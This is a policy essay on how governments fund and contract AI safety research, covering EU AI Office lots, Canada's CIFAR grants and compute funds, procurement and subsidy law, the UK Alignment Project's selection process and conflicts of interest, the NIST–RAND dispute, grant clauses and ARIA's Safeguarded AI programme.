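The nonprofit FAR.AI leads the group that won the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio (2026) calls all of them consortium members. If the work goes wrong, a partner normally answers to the Commission, while a subcontractor answers to the contractor that hired it. Companies can also win these contracts. The consultancy Technopolis Group has the sociotechnical lot until the end of 2028, according to its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026).

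These contracts are small for the number of organisations involved. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.56 million over three years. An even split among the six organisations on the CBRN lot would then give each roughly €87,000 a year, enough for about one specialist. The real lots probably differ in size, but contracts on this scale pay for tests and do little to build up a laboratory that could invent better ones. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and it already has the $500,000 gift from Founders Pledge. The Commission should check whether the gift and the contract pay for the same tests. If they don't, the gift may be a sign that the contract was too small for the job.

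### Paying through an intermediary

Small awards take a lot of staff time, so a ministry may pay another organisation to run them. Canada did this when it founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024. The Logic reported that the federal budget had allocated C$50 million to the institute, including C$27 million for CIFAR, the Toronto research charity that already ran the national AI strategy. CIFAR funds research that scientists propose, under a contribution agreement, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The National Research Council, a federal body, leads the projects that the government directs. This division is sensible because officials do not need a charity to select projects when they already know what research they want.

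In 2025 CIFAR gave C$2.4 million to 12 projects, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Ten of these received C$100,000 each for a year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), which leaves about C$1.4 million for the other two. The four Alignment Project grants followed in February 2026 at C$165,000 each, with a possible second year, and CIFAR added eight more grants in March (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). The announced awards total a little over C$4 million for 24 projects, or about 15% of the C$27 million, some 16 months after the institute's launch. CIFAR was not necessarily slow, because the money is presumably meant to last for years and also has to cover CIFAR's own costs. But the C$27 million a minister might cite for AI safety research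 is the payment to the intermediary, and researchers had been promised far less.

An intermediary also makes choices that look much like policy. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme's directors decided to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI ends humanity. That may well be the right order, but a charity set it. The Government of Canada's register entry lists CIFAR as the recipient and gives broad expected results, such as knowledge for policy makers and the training of skilled staff. Readers have to go to CIFAR's announcements to find the 24 projects.

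Pooled funds bring in more funders. The Alignment Project's backers, for example, have included Schmidt Sciences, a charity, and Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing company. According to the Government of Canada, the project offers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing time, and venture capital from private investors. A member can usually refuse to contribute again, but it can't stop a single disappointing project without the others' agreement. Earmarking a contribution for domestic projects, as Canada seems to have done, lets a minister show voters what they paid for, but it means passing over stronger proposals from elsewhere.

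The United States has planned a variant in which a nonprofit would run a forum called AI Forge. According to Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, NSF and the defence research agency DARPA hoped to launch it in summer 2026. One-year projects would receive about $750,000 to $3 million and would have to share their intellectual property as open source. Only universities could apply, so a private safety laboratory could at most run the forum.

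### Computing time

Some safety research needs expensive chips more than cash. The four Canadian alignment projects, for example, receive computing time as well as money. A funder can provide computing time by building a public computer, paying a laboratory's cloud bill or passing on time that a company has donated.

Canada is funding computing infrastructure on a large scale, though for AI in general. The government has offered up to C$890 million over seven years for a public supercomputer. According to Torys' *Canada launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026), nonprofits and universities can apply to build it, while companies can join only as partners. The builder signs a contribution agreement and must offer significant services within 18 months. The government is also paying the Vector Institute, a Toronto research institute, to add a computing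 cluster for researchers and industry.

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund helps companies pay their cloud bills. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) report in *Canada's new AI strategy includes $500M fund to back key firms* that it had awarded C$66 million to 44 companies by June 2026, an average of C$1.5 million. The government planned to add C$700 million to the fund's C$300 million budget. A company that sells safety tests would have to compete for this money with companies that want to build more powerful products.

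Computing time is easy to control. A laboratory cannot spend it on salaries, the provider can log every hour, and the funder can cut off access within minutes. Its cost is harder to work out. Suppose a funder gives a laboratory 100,000 hours on a chip that rents for £3 an hour. The funder will probably announce a gift worth £300,000, but if the chip would otherwise have stood idle and costs £1 an hour to run, the real cost to the public is £100,000. An official calculating the break-even risk reduction should use the lower figure.

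Computing time also carries a higher risk of capability spillover than most other support, because the chips that test a model can also train a better one. A funder can reduce this risk by approving particular experiments instead of a number of hours. That takes technical staff and slows researchers down when they want to follow up a surprising result.

### Less common routes

A US agency uses a cooperative agreement when it expects to be substantially involved in the work. For instance, government biologists might help a laboratory design tests, drawing on information about dangerous viruses that they could not simply hand over. The laboratory gets expertise it could not buy. But if the tests are poor, the agency will find it awkward to blame the laboratory for a design that agency staff helped write.

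An "other transaction" is an agreement outside most federal procurement rules, available only to agencies that Congress has authorised, such as the Department of Defense and NASA. A small software company might accept one after refusing an ordinary federal contract, because it would not have to adopt the government's accounting methods. The usual patent rules do not apply either, so officials have to negotiate ownership and audit rights themselves. They can get the public a better deal this way if they negotiate well, but if they are hurried they may leave out a term that a standard contract would have included.

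Prizes work best when success is easy to measure. A ministry could offer £500,000 for the first program that finds 95% of the hidden backdoors in a set of AI models, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean ones. It would have to keep the models secret, or entrants would build programs that recognise those models and fail on others. If ten teams each spent £200,000, the ministry would get £2 million of work for £500,000, but at least nine teams would go unpaid, so entering would be a bad bet for a small nonprofit. Staged challenges, like ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, reduce this risk by paying teams as they go and dropping some at each stage.

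Governments can also buy shares in companies, though not in nonprofits, which have none to sell. Hemmadi and McIntyre reported that Canada planned a C$500 million fund that might take stakes in promising AI companies. Owning shares would let taxpayers profit if a safety company did well, but it could also compromise the state as a regulator. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, has suggested that governments may hesitate to enforce the AI Act against companies they are investing in. A state that owned part of a testing company would also share the company's dependence on developers' fees.

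### When the law limits the choice

Whether a payment is a grant or a contract depends on its purpose and terms, not its name. In the US, a 1977 law requires an agency to use a contract when the main purpose of the payment is to acquire something for the agency's own use. The test in European and British law is similar, and turns on whether the recipient has to deliver something in return for the money. DSIT's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* plainly meets that test, since the AI Security Institute was itself the customer in a purchase of about £64,000.

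Purchases above a certain value normally require a competition. For a British ministry buying services, the threshold is a little under £140,000, including VAT. Both EU and British law make an exception, important for AI safety, for some research services that benefit the wider public and not just the buyer. A ministry may therefore be free to choose a laboratory without a tender if it pays the laboratory to invent a test and publish it, but usually not if it wants to keep the test for itself.

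Another exception applies when only one supplier can do the job. In 2025 DSIT used it to give Mila, the Montréal AI institute, a £720,000 contract to deliver the next *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Mila was to recruit and pay the writers. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) argues that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that this "cannot be achieved through a different organisation". The argument is a little circular, since ministers had appointed Bengio and his appointment ruled out every supplier but his own institute. Under procurement law, DSIT had to publish its reasoning before it signed. It then published the award and observed a standstill of eight working days to give rivals time to object.

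Subsidy law addresses a different danger, that public money will help one business against its competitors. Under EU state aid rules, a member state may not give a selective advantage to an organisation that sells goods or services if this could distort competition and trade within the EU, unless an exemption applies or the Commission approves it. The rules also cover nonprofits that operate in a market. Suppose a German ministry gives €2 million to a nonprofit that sells security tests to banks. If the nonprofit uses the money to cut its prices, the grant is probably state aid, and the nonprofit may have to repay it with interest. If it uses the money for independent research and publishes the results openly, the grant normally falls outside the rules, provided the nonprofit keeps separate accounts for its commercial work.

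Since Brexit, British ministries have assessed their own subsidies against the principles in the Subsidy Control Act 2022, and a competitor can challenge a subsidy at the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The UK and the EU both have lighter rules for small sums, up to £315,000 over three financial years in the UK and generally €300,000 over three years in the EU. A Challenge Fund grant of £200,000 fits under the British limit if the recipient has not already used too much of it. A contract can also contain a subsidy if the government pays more than the market price, and an open tender is the easiest way to show that it has not overpaid.

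### Signs of the wrong route

A grant that specifies products to be delivered, as a purchase order would, deserves closer scrutiny. In 2024 the European Commission offered a grant for a pilot of future AI testing facilities (*Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, 2024). Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists deliverables that include a tested set of tools for those facilities and training material for the authorities that check AI products. About a year and a half later, the AI Office used a contract to buy tests for its own enforcement work. A grant was defensible for the pilot because the facilities did not exist yet and authorities across the EU could benefit from its lessons. But the recipient of an EU grant normally owns the results, so the Commission needed to secure the right to use and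 change the tools, or a future testing facility could have to pay for them again.

The opposite mistake is to buy open-ended research under a contract. A laboratory might agree to deliver 40 tests in two years, then discover after three months that new models pass all of them. With a grant, it could tell the funder and change direction, but under a contract it would have to renegotiate or be paid to deliver 40 useless tests.

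Using an intermediary can also hide from the public who did the work. In October 2024 DSIT hired a small company, Smarter Society, to administer a fund through which the AI Security Institute would obtain tests of dangerous abilities from outsiders. DSIT's notice (2025) lists the contract at £2.3 million but does not name anyone who supplied a test or separate the company's fee from the money it passed on. DSIT published the notice on 9 October 2025, almost a year after the award and six months after the contract had ended. There may be good reasons to withhold the names of people who write tests about weapons, but they do not justify withholding the size of the fee or publishing the notice so late.

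## Choosing who gets the money

The Alignment Project, the British-led pooled fund, received more than 800 applications in its first round and funded 60 of them. The AI Security Institute chose them through a series of steps that most public research funders use in some form, each of which guards against a particular mistake or abuse. A direct award skips most of these steps, so it is quicker to arrange but harder to defend.

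### From the call to the decision

A funder starts by publishing a call for applications, so that people who don't know the officials can compete with people who do. The call for the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. Applicants could email questions, but the institute replied only in a public document, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so that nobody gained an advantage from private advice.

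Eligibility rules exclude applicants whom the funder could not hold to an agreement. Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country could apply, but the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the organisation for the whole grant, which prevented most PhD students from leading a project. Independent researchers could still apply, and the institute would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the money.

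Expert review guards against proposals that sound impressive and would not work. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets five criteria, and a proposal had to pass them all:

- The research is relevant to the fund's aims.
- The plan is feasible within the time and budget.
- The approach is new, and more than a small improvement on earlier work.
- Somebody could act on the results.
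- The team and the resources it asks for are likely to deliver.

The first application form had space for 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget, plus a list of the applicant's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. Research Sponsors, who are members of the AI Security Institute's staff, judged these forms. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor's help. A separate panel assessed the result, because a sponsor who has worked on a proposal for weeks will probably want it to win. The institute calls this "advocacy bias".

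Conflict checks guard against reviewers who might help a friend or employer, or hurt a rival. Ranking is necessary because more proposals may pass than the fund can afford, and written scores make it harder for an official to move a favoured proposal above the funding cut-off. In the Alignment Project, the panel made recommendations and a Selection Board decided.

Due diligence protects the money from fraud and insolvency. The institute checked each applicant's legal registration and finances, and could reject one that looked financially unstable. This makes sense when the funder pays in arrears, but it can exclude the organisations that most need public money. A nonprofit that has just lost its main donor, as Redwood may have in 2024 judging by its income, could fail the financial check even if a grant would pay for much work that would not otherwise happen.

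Finally, the funder publishes its decision, so outsiders can look for favouritism and rejected applicants can see who won. The institute published a list of the winners but gave rejected applicants no individual feedback. This saved its staff a lot of work but kept applicants from spotting a reviewer's mistakes.

### Where most applicants lost

The AI Security Institute announced the awards in February 2026 in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of all those submitted. According to the UK government, the winners came from eight countries.

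The announcement gives £27 million as the total funding available, but the AI Security Institute now says more than £27 million has been awarded. If the 60 projects received the full £27 million, the average was £450,000.

About 700 of the roughly 740 rejected applications were turned down before they reached the independent panel. The panel and the Selection Board rejected only 41. Some of the 700 were presumably ineligible, but the institute's own staff judged the rest. A researcher whose approach the staff found unconvincing was therefore unlikely to get a second opinion. The staff also had to work fast, because the first results were due only a week after the application deadline.

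The institute could check cheaply whether good proposals were lost in this way by giving outside experts a random 70 of the 700 rejected forms, without telling them the outcome. If the experts would have shortlisted two, the first stage worked well. If they would have shortlisted 20, the first stage probably lost about 200 proposals that deserved a closer look, and the next round should use outside reviewers from the start.

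A second round may not open soon. In February the UK government expected one to open in the summer of 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gave applicants the same date. By August the institute had changed its notice to say it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to run further academic grant programmes. It gave no reason in the notice. If it means "academic" strictly, private nonprofits may have lost one of their few large sources of British public money. The change also affects applicants whom the institute had told they could revise and resubmit their proposals.

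### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

The institute's first grant scheme brought in outsiders earlier. Two established public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, led the evaluation of the Systemic AI Safety Grants. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed those 82, and the institute made the final choice.

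| | Alignment Project | Systemic AI Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 800 | over 300 |
| Who judged the first stage | the institute's Research Sponsors | over 150 external reviewers |
| Shortlisted | 101 | 82 |
| Who judged the second stage | a panel independent of the sponsors | an outside expert panel |
| Who decided | Selection Board; each funder could also score | the institute |
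| Funded | 60 | 20 |
| Share of applications funded | at most 7.5% | at most 6.7% |
| Usual size of grant | £50,000 to £1 million | up to £200,000 |

The chance of success was similar, but the institute had much more freedom at the end of the Systemic scheme, when it chose 20 projects from 82. The announcement does not include the panel's ranking. If the institute took the panel's top 20, the outsiders in effect decided. If it chose others to balance the subjects, that could also have been a good decision, but the institute should have explained its choice.

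The smaller scheme also required less paperwork. Its call, the UK government's *Systemic Safety Grants*, did not require a detailed budget, which is reasonable for a one-year exploratory grant but gives reviewers little basis for comparing costs. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reported that the scheme would start with £4 million and grow to £8.5 million.

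Universities led 17 of the 20 projects. The other leaders were the Alan Turing Institute (a research charity), Newton's Tree (a company) and the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive (a government regulator). Companies were partners in a few other projects. An open competition may not bring much money to private AI safety organisations, perhaps because universities have offices that help staff apply for grants. A ministry that wants to build up private laboratories may need a separate call for them, or at least a simpler application form.

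### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Few people know enough about AI alignment to judge a technical proposal, and many of these people know the applicants, work with them or compete with them. The press also has ties to the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* disclosed that the publication's main funder was Open Philanthropy, the field's biggest donor.

Yoshua Bengio's position, as recorded in the funder's own publications, shows the difficulty. DSIT named him as an adviser when it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, and he was still on the advisory board when the awards were announced. The AI Security Institute named LawZero, which he founded, among the 60 winners and gave its Scientist AI project as the first of three examples.

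They do not show that Bengio helped to choose LawZero. According to the AI Security Institute, the advisers "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund, and a government press release describes the advisory board as leading it. But the published procedure gives the decisions to the Selection Board and does not mention the advisers. LawZero's project also fits the fund's aims closely, and it could well have won even if Bengio had not been an adviser.

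The institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Its guidance does not require advisers or funders to withdraw from decisions in which they have an interest, though it may have had such a rule internally. There is no evidence of wrongdoing here, but the public has to trust that somebody handled the conflict properly.

The government could also have disclosed Bengio's two roles more clearly. Its list of advisers gave his posts at the Université de Montréal and Mila but left out LawZero. The announcement of the awards named him as LawZero's founder but left out that he advised the fund, so readers had to compare the two pages to see the connection. If he stayed out of the decision, the government could have settled the matter by saying so in one sentence of the announcement.

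Schmidt Sciences, which co-funds the project, was more open. It disclosed that it had supported Bengio's safety research and that another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, was one of its grantees. The advisers also include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a scientist at Google DeepMind. A board with no such ties would probably know much less about alignment.

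A reviewer with a conflict of interest over one proposal sometimes needs to withdraw from decisions on others too. Suppose ten laboratories compete for five grants and a reviewer works for one of them. She leaves the room when the panel discusses her own laboratory, but she scores the other nine. By marking each rival down a little, she can help her employer as much as if she had scored its proposal herself. She should therefore stay out of the whole competition, or at least the group of proposals that her laboratory's competes with.

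Advisers who set priorities can also give their own organisations an advantage. If an adviser persuades a fund to prioritise a kind of AI system that only three laboratories in the world build, and one of them is the adviser's, that laboratory gains most of its advantage before anybody applies. A funder could bar advisers' organisations from the next round, but in a field this small it would lose either good advisers or good applicants. It would be more practical for the funder to let them apply, send their proposals to reviewers the advisers did not choose, and publish the connection and how it handled it. The US National Science Foundation was stricter with its partner Open Philanthropy, whose staff could not join any proposal to their joint programme.

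### What a developer's money can influence

The Alignment Project gets public money from bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, including UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Renaissance Philanthropy and several other private funders also contribute, as do four technology companies with a commercial interest in what alignment research finds: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

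OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That is nearly half of the £12 million that the fund added in February 2026, and enough for about 12 projects of average size. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and only allows the fund to support more of the "already-vetted, high-quality projects". Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the grant.

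The dates support OpenAI's account. Full applications were due in October 2025, four months before the company announced its grant, so researchers are unlikely to have written their proposals to please it. But the AI Security Institute had told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI's statement amounts to an assurance that it did not use this power, though the rule would still let a company mark down a project that threatened its interests. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been partners since the launch, and the announcement of the awards does not mention whether they or any other funder scored proposals.

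A company could also influence the research without voting on proposals, for example by pushing for subjects that help its products. Developers benefit from alignment research because they want models that follow instructions, while a study of whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises would probably fall outside the fund's scope. Under one criterion, reviewers consider industry's needs along with those of regulators, and the institute refers applicants to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood for ideas in its list of priority research areas. This doesn't prove that companies chose the subject. Governments also want controllable AI, and OpenAI joined after the institute had set the priorities.

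Funders may also influence research through the terms of the grant. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* warns that other funders' conditions may differ from the ministry's standard ones. The institute also told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. Before signing, researchers need to know whether a company, or an investor in it, would have any say over a paper that reports a flaw in the company's model.

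A fund that gets a fifth of its money from one company has a reason to keep that company happy so that it renews its support, even if nobody asks for a favour. Testers who depend on a developer for repeat business have the same problem, although a pooled fund with 16 backers is in a stronger position than a small testing company.

People can also connect a company to a fund. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became an adviser to the Alignment Project in 2025, before OpenAI contributed any money. There is no sign that he influenced the grants or OpenAI's decision to contribute, but the funder should state the connection beside his name, as Schmidt Sciences did with its own grant to him.

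The institute could remove most of these doubts by changing a few rules. Companies would pay into a shared fund before applications open, for several years at a time, and would have no right to see or score proposals. They might then give less, but a ministry that believes the research is worth funding should accept that, because the research is less useful to the public as independent evidence if a developer appears to have chosen which projects to fund.

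### The case for a direct award

Awarding money by competition takes time. Nearly seven months passed between the Alignment Project's launch and the announcement of its winners. A government that needs a new test before a dangerous model is released may not be able to wait that long.

Applicants also bear costs, which never appear in the funder's accounts. If each of the 800 first applications took three working days and each of the 101 full ones took another 15, applicants spent about 3,900 days in total. At £400 a day, that is nearly £1.6 million, or about 6% of the £27 million on offer, and most applicants got nothing for it. These figures are invented, but on this estimate a competition seems affordable for a large fund and wasteful if only one applicant could win.

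People usually disagree about whether there is only one possible recipient. A laboratory may be the only one with a particular idea, dataset or scientist, but it is much less likely to be the only one that could reduce the risk. LawZero is the only candidate if the ministry describes its goal as "build Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI", but there are many possible teams if the goal is "find a reliable way to monitor AI agents". Officials can make a direct award look necessary by defining the goal narrowly enough, much as DSIT's choice of Bengio to chair the *International AI Safety Report* left Mila as the only possible contractor.

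Favouritism is the best-known danger of a direct award. A minister may choose a famous scientist because the announcement will look good, or an official may choose a former colleague. But honest officials can also choose poorly when they have only one proposal to consider. They may overrate its methods because they have not seen what another team would do for the same money.

Losing price comparison in a direct award matters less for research than for an ordinary purchase, because research competitions often do little to compare prices. The Alignment Project told applicants that asking for more money would not reduce their chances if they could justify it. Its reviewers judged whether each budget was reasonable, which reviewers can also do with a single proposal. But without other teams' budgets for comparison, they may not notice that a laboratory is paying twice the usual price for computing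 time.

Under British rules for government grants, competition is the default and ministries are expected to justify any exception in their business case. This seems right for AI safety too. The case for an exception is strongest for small, urgent work that only one team has the data or access to do. There is least reason to skip competition for a large award that lasts for years, because a few months of competition would add little to the total time.

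### The dispute over NIST and RAND

In late 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement standards, was setting up an AI safety institute. On 14 December six leading members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, among the signatories.

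The lawmakers objected to how NIST planned to choose its research partners. According to Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff told the committee on 2 November that the agency intended to give AI safety grants to two outside groups. A spokesperson for Lucas said there was no apparent competition or public notice. The lawmakers grew more concerned when NIST failed to mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November and at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December.

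The letter also criticised the quality of the field, saying that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and offer no evidence for their claims. It asked NIST to hold them to the same scientific standards as other recipients of federal research money. A footnote cited a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a large American think tank, as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

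The letter did not name the intended recipients, but Politico, citing two unnamed people, identified RAND as one of them. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Its staff had also helped with President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST the job of setting up the institute. Critics saw RAND as having helped to shape a government programme that might now pay it. RAND's supporters could answer that the government had consulted RAND, and might fund it, because it employed people who knew the subject.

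NIST replied that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. It would not say whether it had told the committee's staff about RAND. Its spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that NIST had received the letter and said it would respond "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about the partnership.

On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, though this may have been unrelated to the letter. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* shows that criticism of the planned grant continued into the new year. It is unclear from public reporting whether NIST ever gave RAND the money.

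RAND's ties came up again in September 2024, when Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to ask RAND for a list of every federal grant and contract since January 2021 that related to AI or misinformation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He described RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, as one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, but Anthropic has stated that Matheny left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. In the highly partisan letter, Cruz accuses the Biden administration of censorship and does not mention the planned NIST award. The letter is poor evidence that RAND did anything wrong, but it shows how long an organisation's connections can remain a political problem.

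The House letter is more serious, because members of both parties signed it and most of its complaint was about procedure. NIST may have had a good case for choosing RAND, which has expertise on biological weapons. But it said nothing about the plan at two meetings where it could have explained it, and its silence made an ordinary research grant look secret. NIST could easily have published a notice in early November giving the purpose, the proposed recipients and the reasons.

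### Memoranda of understanding and other early choices

A government can favour an organisation before it pays anything. In August 2025 Canada signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models, to explore uses of its technology in the public service. Such a memorandum is a statement of intent and usually does not oblige either side to spend money, so procurement rules may not apply.

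Critics of this approach object that ministers choose a company before anyone has compared it with its rivals. The company learns what officials want, and officials get used to its products. By the time the government holds a competition, officials may have written the requirements around those products. Cohere is a developer, not a safety organisation, but the same could happen with a testing company that helps a ministry draft its first safety standards.

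Memoranda are useful when officials don't yet know what they need, because talking to companies is a sensible way to find out. A ministry can reduce the unfairness by offering the same terms to any organisation that meets published conditions. It can also share what it learned with every bidder before a competition begins.

Similar safeguards can make a direct award easier to defend. Suppose a ministry wants to give £5 million to a laboratory that it believes is unique. It could announce the planned award and give others 30 days to show that they could do the work. If no credible team replies, the claim of uniqueness looks much stronger. If three do, the ministry can hold a short competition between them and the laboratory. Meanwhile, two or three outside experts with no ties to the laboratory could review its proposal and compare its budget with those of similar projects. The ministry could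 also commit only £1 million at first and release the rest after a second review, so that a bad choice caught at that point would cost the public £1 million instead of £5 million.

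## Writing the conditions into the agreement

A ministry can hold back the second stage of an award only if the agreement sets out what the laboratory must do to receive it. Lantern Lab, the invented nonprofit that spent its grant on a chatbot, broke no conditions because its two-page grant letter contained hardly any. The table compares vague and strict wordings for nine common clauses. All the wordings and figures are invented.

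| Clause | Weak wording | Strong wording | What the strong wording costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and eligible costs | The laboratory will use the grant for research on safe AI. | The laboratory will use the grant only for the project in annex A and the costs in annex B. | It needs permission to follow a better idea. |
| Milestones and payment | The ministry will pay a third of the grant each year. | The ministry will pay each instalment after an outside reviewer confirms the milestone. | Reviewers' fees, and a shortage of cash if a review runs late |
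| Reporting | The laboratory will send a yearly summary. | Every quarter the laboratory will report its spending, its results and any test that failed or that it dropped. | Several weeks of staff time a year |
| Ownership and publication | The laboratory owns the results and will publish where appropriate. | The laboratory owns the results, lets the ministry use them free of charge, and will publish within six months unless the security or spillover clause applies. | Less income from sales, so some companies will not apply |
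| Sensitive findings | The laboratory will handle sensitive findings responsibly. | The laboratory will keep such findings on agreed secure systems and tell the ministry within two working days. | Secure computers, vetted staff and slower collaboration |
| Capability spillover | The laboratory will consider the wider effects of its work. | The laboratory will not release code or models until outside reviewers have assessed whether they make AI more powerful. | Delay, and fewer people able to check the work |
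| Donors and pay | The laboratory will manage conflicts of interest. | The laboratory will publish all gifts above £50,000, take no money from developers it tests, and charge the grant at most £150,000 a year for any salary. | Lost gifts, and staff who leave for companies |
| Recovery | The ministry may request the return of unspent money. | The laboratory will repay, within 30 days, unspent money and anything it spent outside annex B. | The laboratory must keep reserves. |
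| Termination | The parties may end the agreement by consent. | The ministry may end the agreement after two missed milestones, with written reasons, 60 days' notice and payment of unavoidable costs. | The public pays for some work it no longer wants. |

Meeting all of these conditions is too expensive for small grants. If the reports and checks take 30 working days a year at £400 a day, they cost £12,000. That is 12% of a one-year grant of £100,000, but 0.4% of an award that pays £3 million a year.

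### Two British agreements

DSIT's *Grant Funding Agreement* is the standard text for projects that DSIT funds through the Alignment Project. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) is the equivalent for ARIA's grants. DSIT reviews each project monthly and ties each instalment to deliverables, while ARIA reviews its grants quarterly. After a review, either funder can change the amount, redefine the expected results, demand improvements or end the grant.

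DSIT can also change the project or the sum at any time with reasonable written notice, but the recipient may not change the project. ARIA needs the recipient's agreement to a change, which the recipient may not unreasonably refuse. A laboratory that has hired three people for 18 months is much safer under ARIA's terms.

The agreements differ most on recovering money. DSIT can demand the whole grant back after a default, and defaults include progress that DSIT considers unsatisfactory. ARIA can demand full repayment only for serious wrongdoing, such as fraud, or when a grant breaks subsidy law. ARIA's approach is better for research, because a laboratory that might have to repay £1 million after an honest failure will choose easy problems or hide its bad results. Refusing the next payment is enough of a penalty for failure, and a funder should reclaim only money that the recipient misspent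 or did not spend.

Both funders leave ownership of the results with the recipient. DSIT does not require the recipient to publish them, but it gets a permanent, free licence to use and publish them in support of other projects, so it could release a useful test that the recipient had kept to itself. ARIA expects recipients to sell what they can, and charges an extra 25% on income from foreign buyers. That may suit a new kind of computer chip, but it discourages the inventor of a safety test from giving the test away.

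DSIT requires the recipient to name any other funder of the project before taking that funder's money, and the ministry can refuse. Officials could therefore stop a developer from paying for part of a study of its own model. The agreement does not cap pay, and a cap is hard to set well. If a researcher could earn £400,000 at a company and the grant covers only £150,000, the laboratory may ask a donor for the difference, which gives the donor more influence.

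Neither funder lets recipients spend a grant on lobbying, which affects safety organisations that also campaign for new laws. DSIT does let them give evidence to parliamentary committees and answer public consultations. ARIA's rule on departing researchers is useful for small teams. When a key researcher leaves, the recipient has 60 days to propose a successor or agree to transfer the grant, and ARIA can end the grant if it accepts neither.

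DSIT's published example still contains drafting errors. Several references in the clauses on default and termination point to a "paragraph 0", and a drafter has left a comment beside the list of defaults asking whether to change it. Recipients should check that these errors have been corrected before they sign.

A well-drafted clause does nothing if officials never use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Blank Checks for Black Boxes* reports that US agencies reclaim money for procedural faults but "almost never withhold federal funds" when recipients break the substantive terms. Officials can prove that a receipt is missing more easily than they can prove that research is weak, but a measurable milestone makes weak research easier to prove.

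### Limits on capability spillover

Suppose a laboratory finds a way for a monitoring program to read an AI agent's activity logs at a tenth of the usual cost. The same method might also make the agents cheaper to run. DSIT's agreement has no clause on capability spillover, so the laboratory could publish the method without asking anyone.

A workable clause needs a trigger, reviewers and a deadline. The trigger could be the release of code or of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or a training run above an agreed size. Two outside experts, at least one of whom builds AI systems, would estimate how much the work helps safety, how much it adds to the power of AI, and how soon others would discover it anyway. They would have 30 days to approve the release, restrict it to named users or delay it for up to a year. Without a deadline, a cautious panel could hold up useful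 safety work indefinitely.

The definition also has to be narrow. A test that shows where a model fails also shows its developer what to improve, so a clause that applied to anything that might help a developer would cover nearly all safety research. It makes more sense to exempt ordinary tests and review only new training methods, new models and tools that make agents much cheaper or more capable. Reviewers will still make mistakes, because nobody can reliably predict these effects.

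### ARIA's £59 million programme

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and is due to end it in late 2027. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check what another AI proposed to do against a mathematical model of the world. If an AI proposed changing the output of several power stations, for example, the gatekeeper would need a proof that the risk of a blackout stayed below an agreed limit before allowing the change.

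The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. ARIA's list of funded *Safeguarded AI* projects includes 22 on the theory behind the tools. University researchers lead 16 of them, independent researchers lead two, and the other four are at small organisations such as Topos Research UK and Hashberg Ltd. ARIA offered another £14.2 million for software, and Innovate UK Business Connect expected three to six teams to receive it (*Safeguarded AI*, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the social and legal side of the work lists six more teams. The applications included a project led by the start-up HASH on supplying medicines more reliably.

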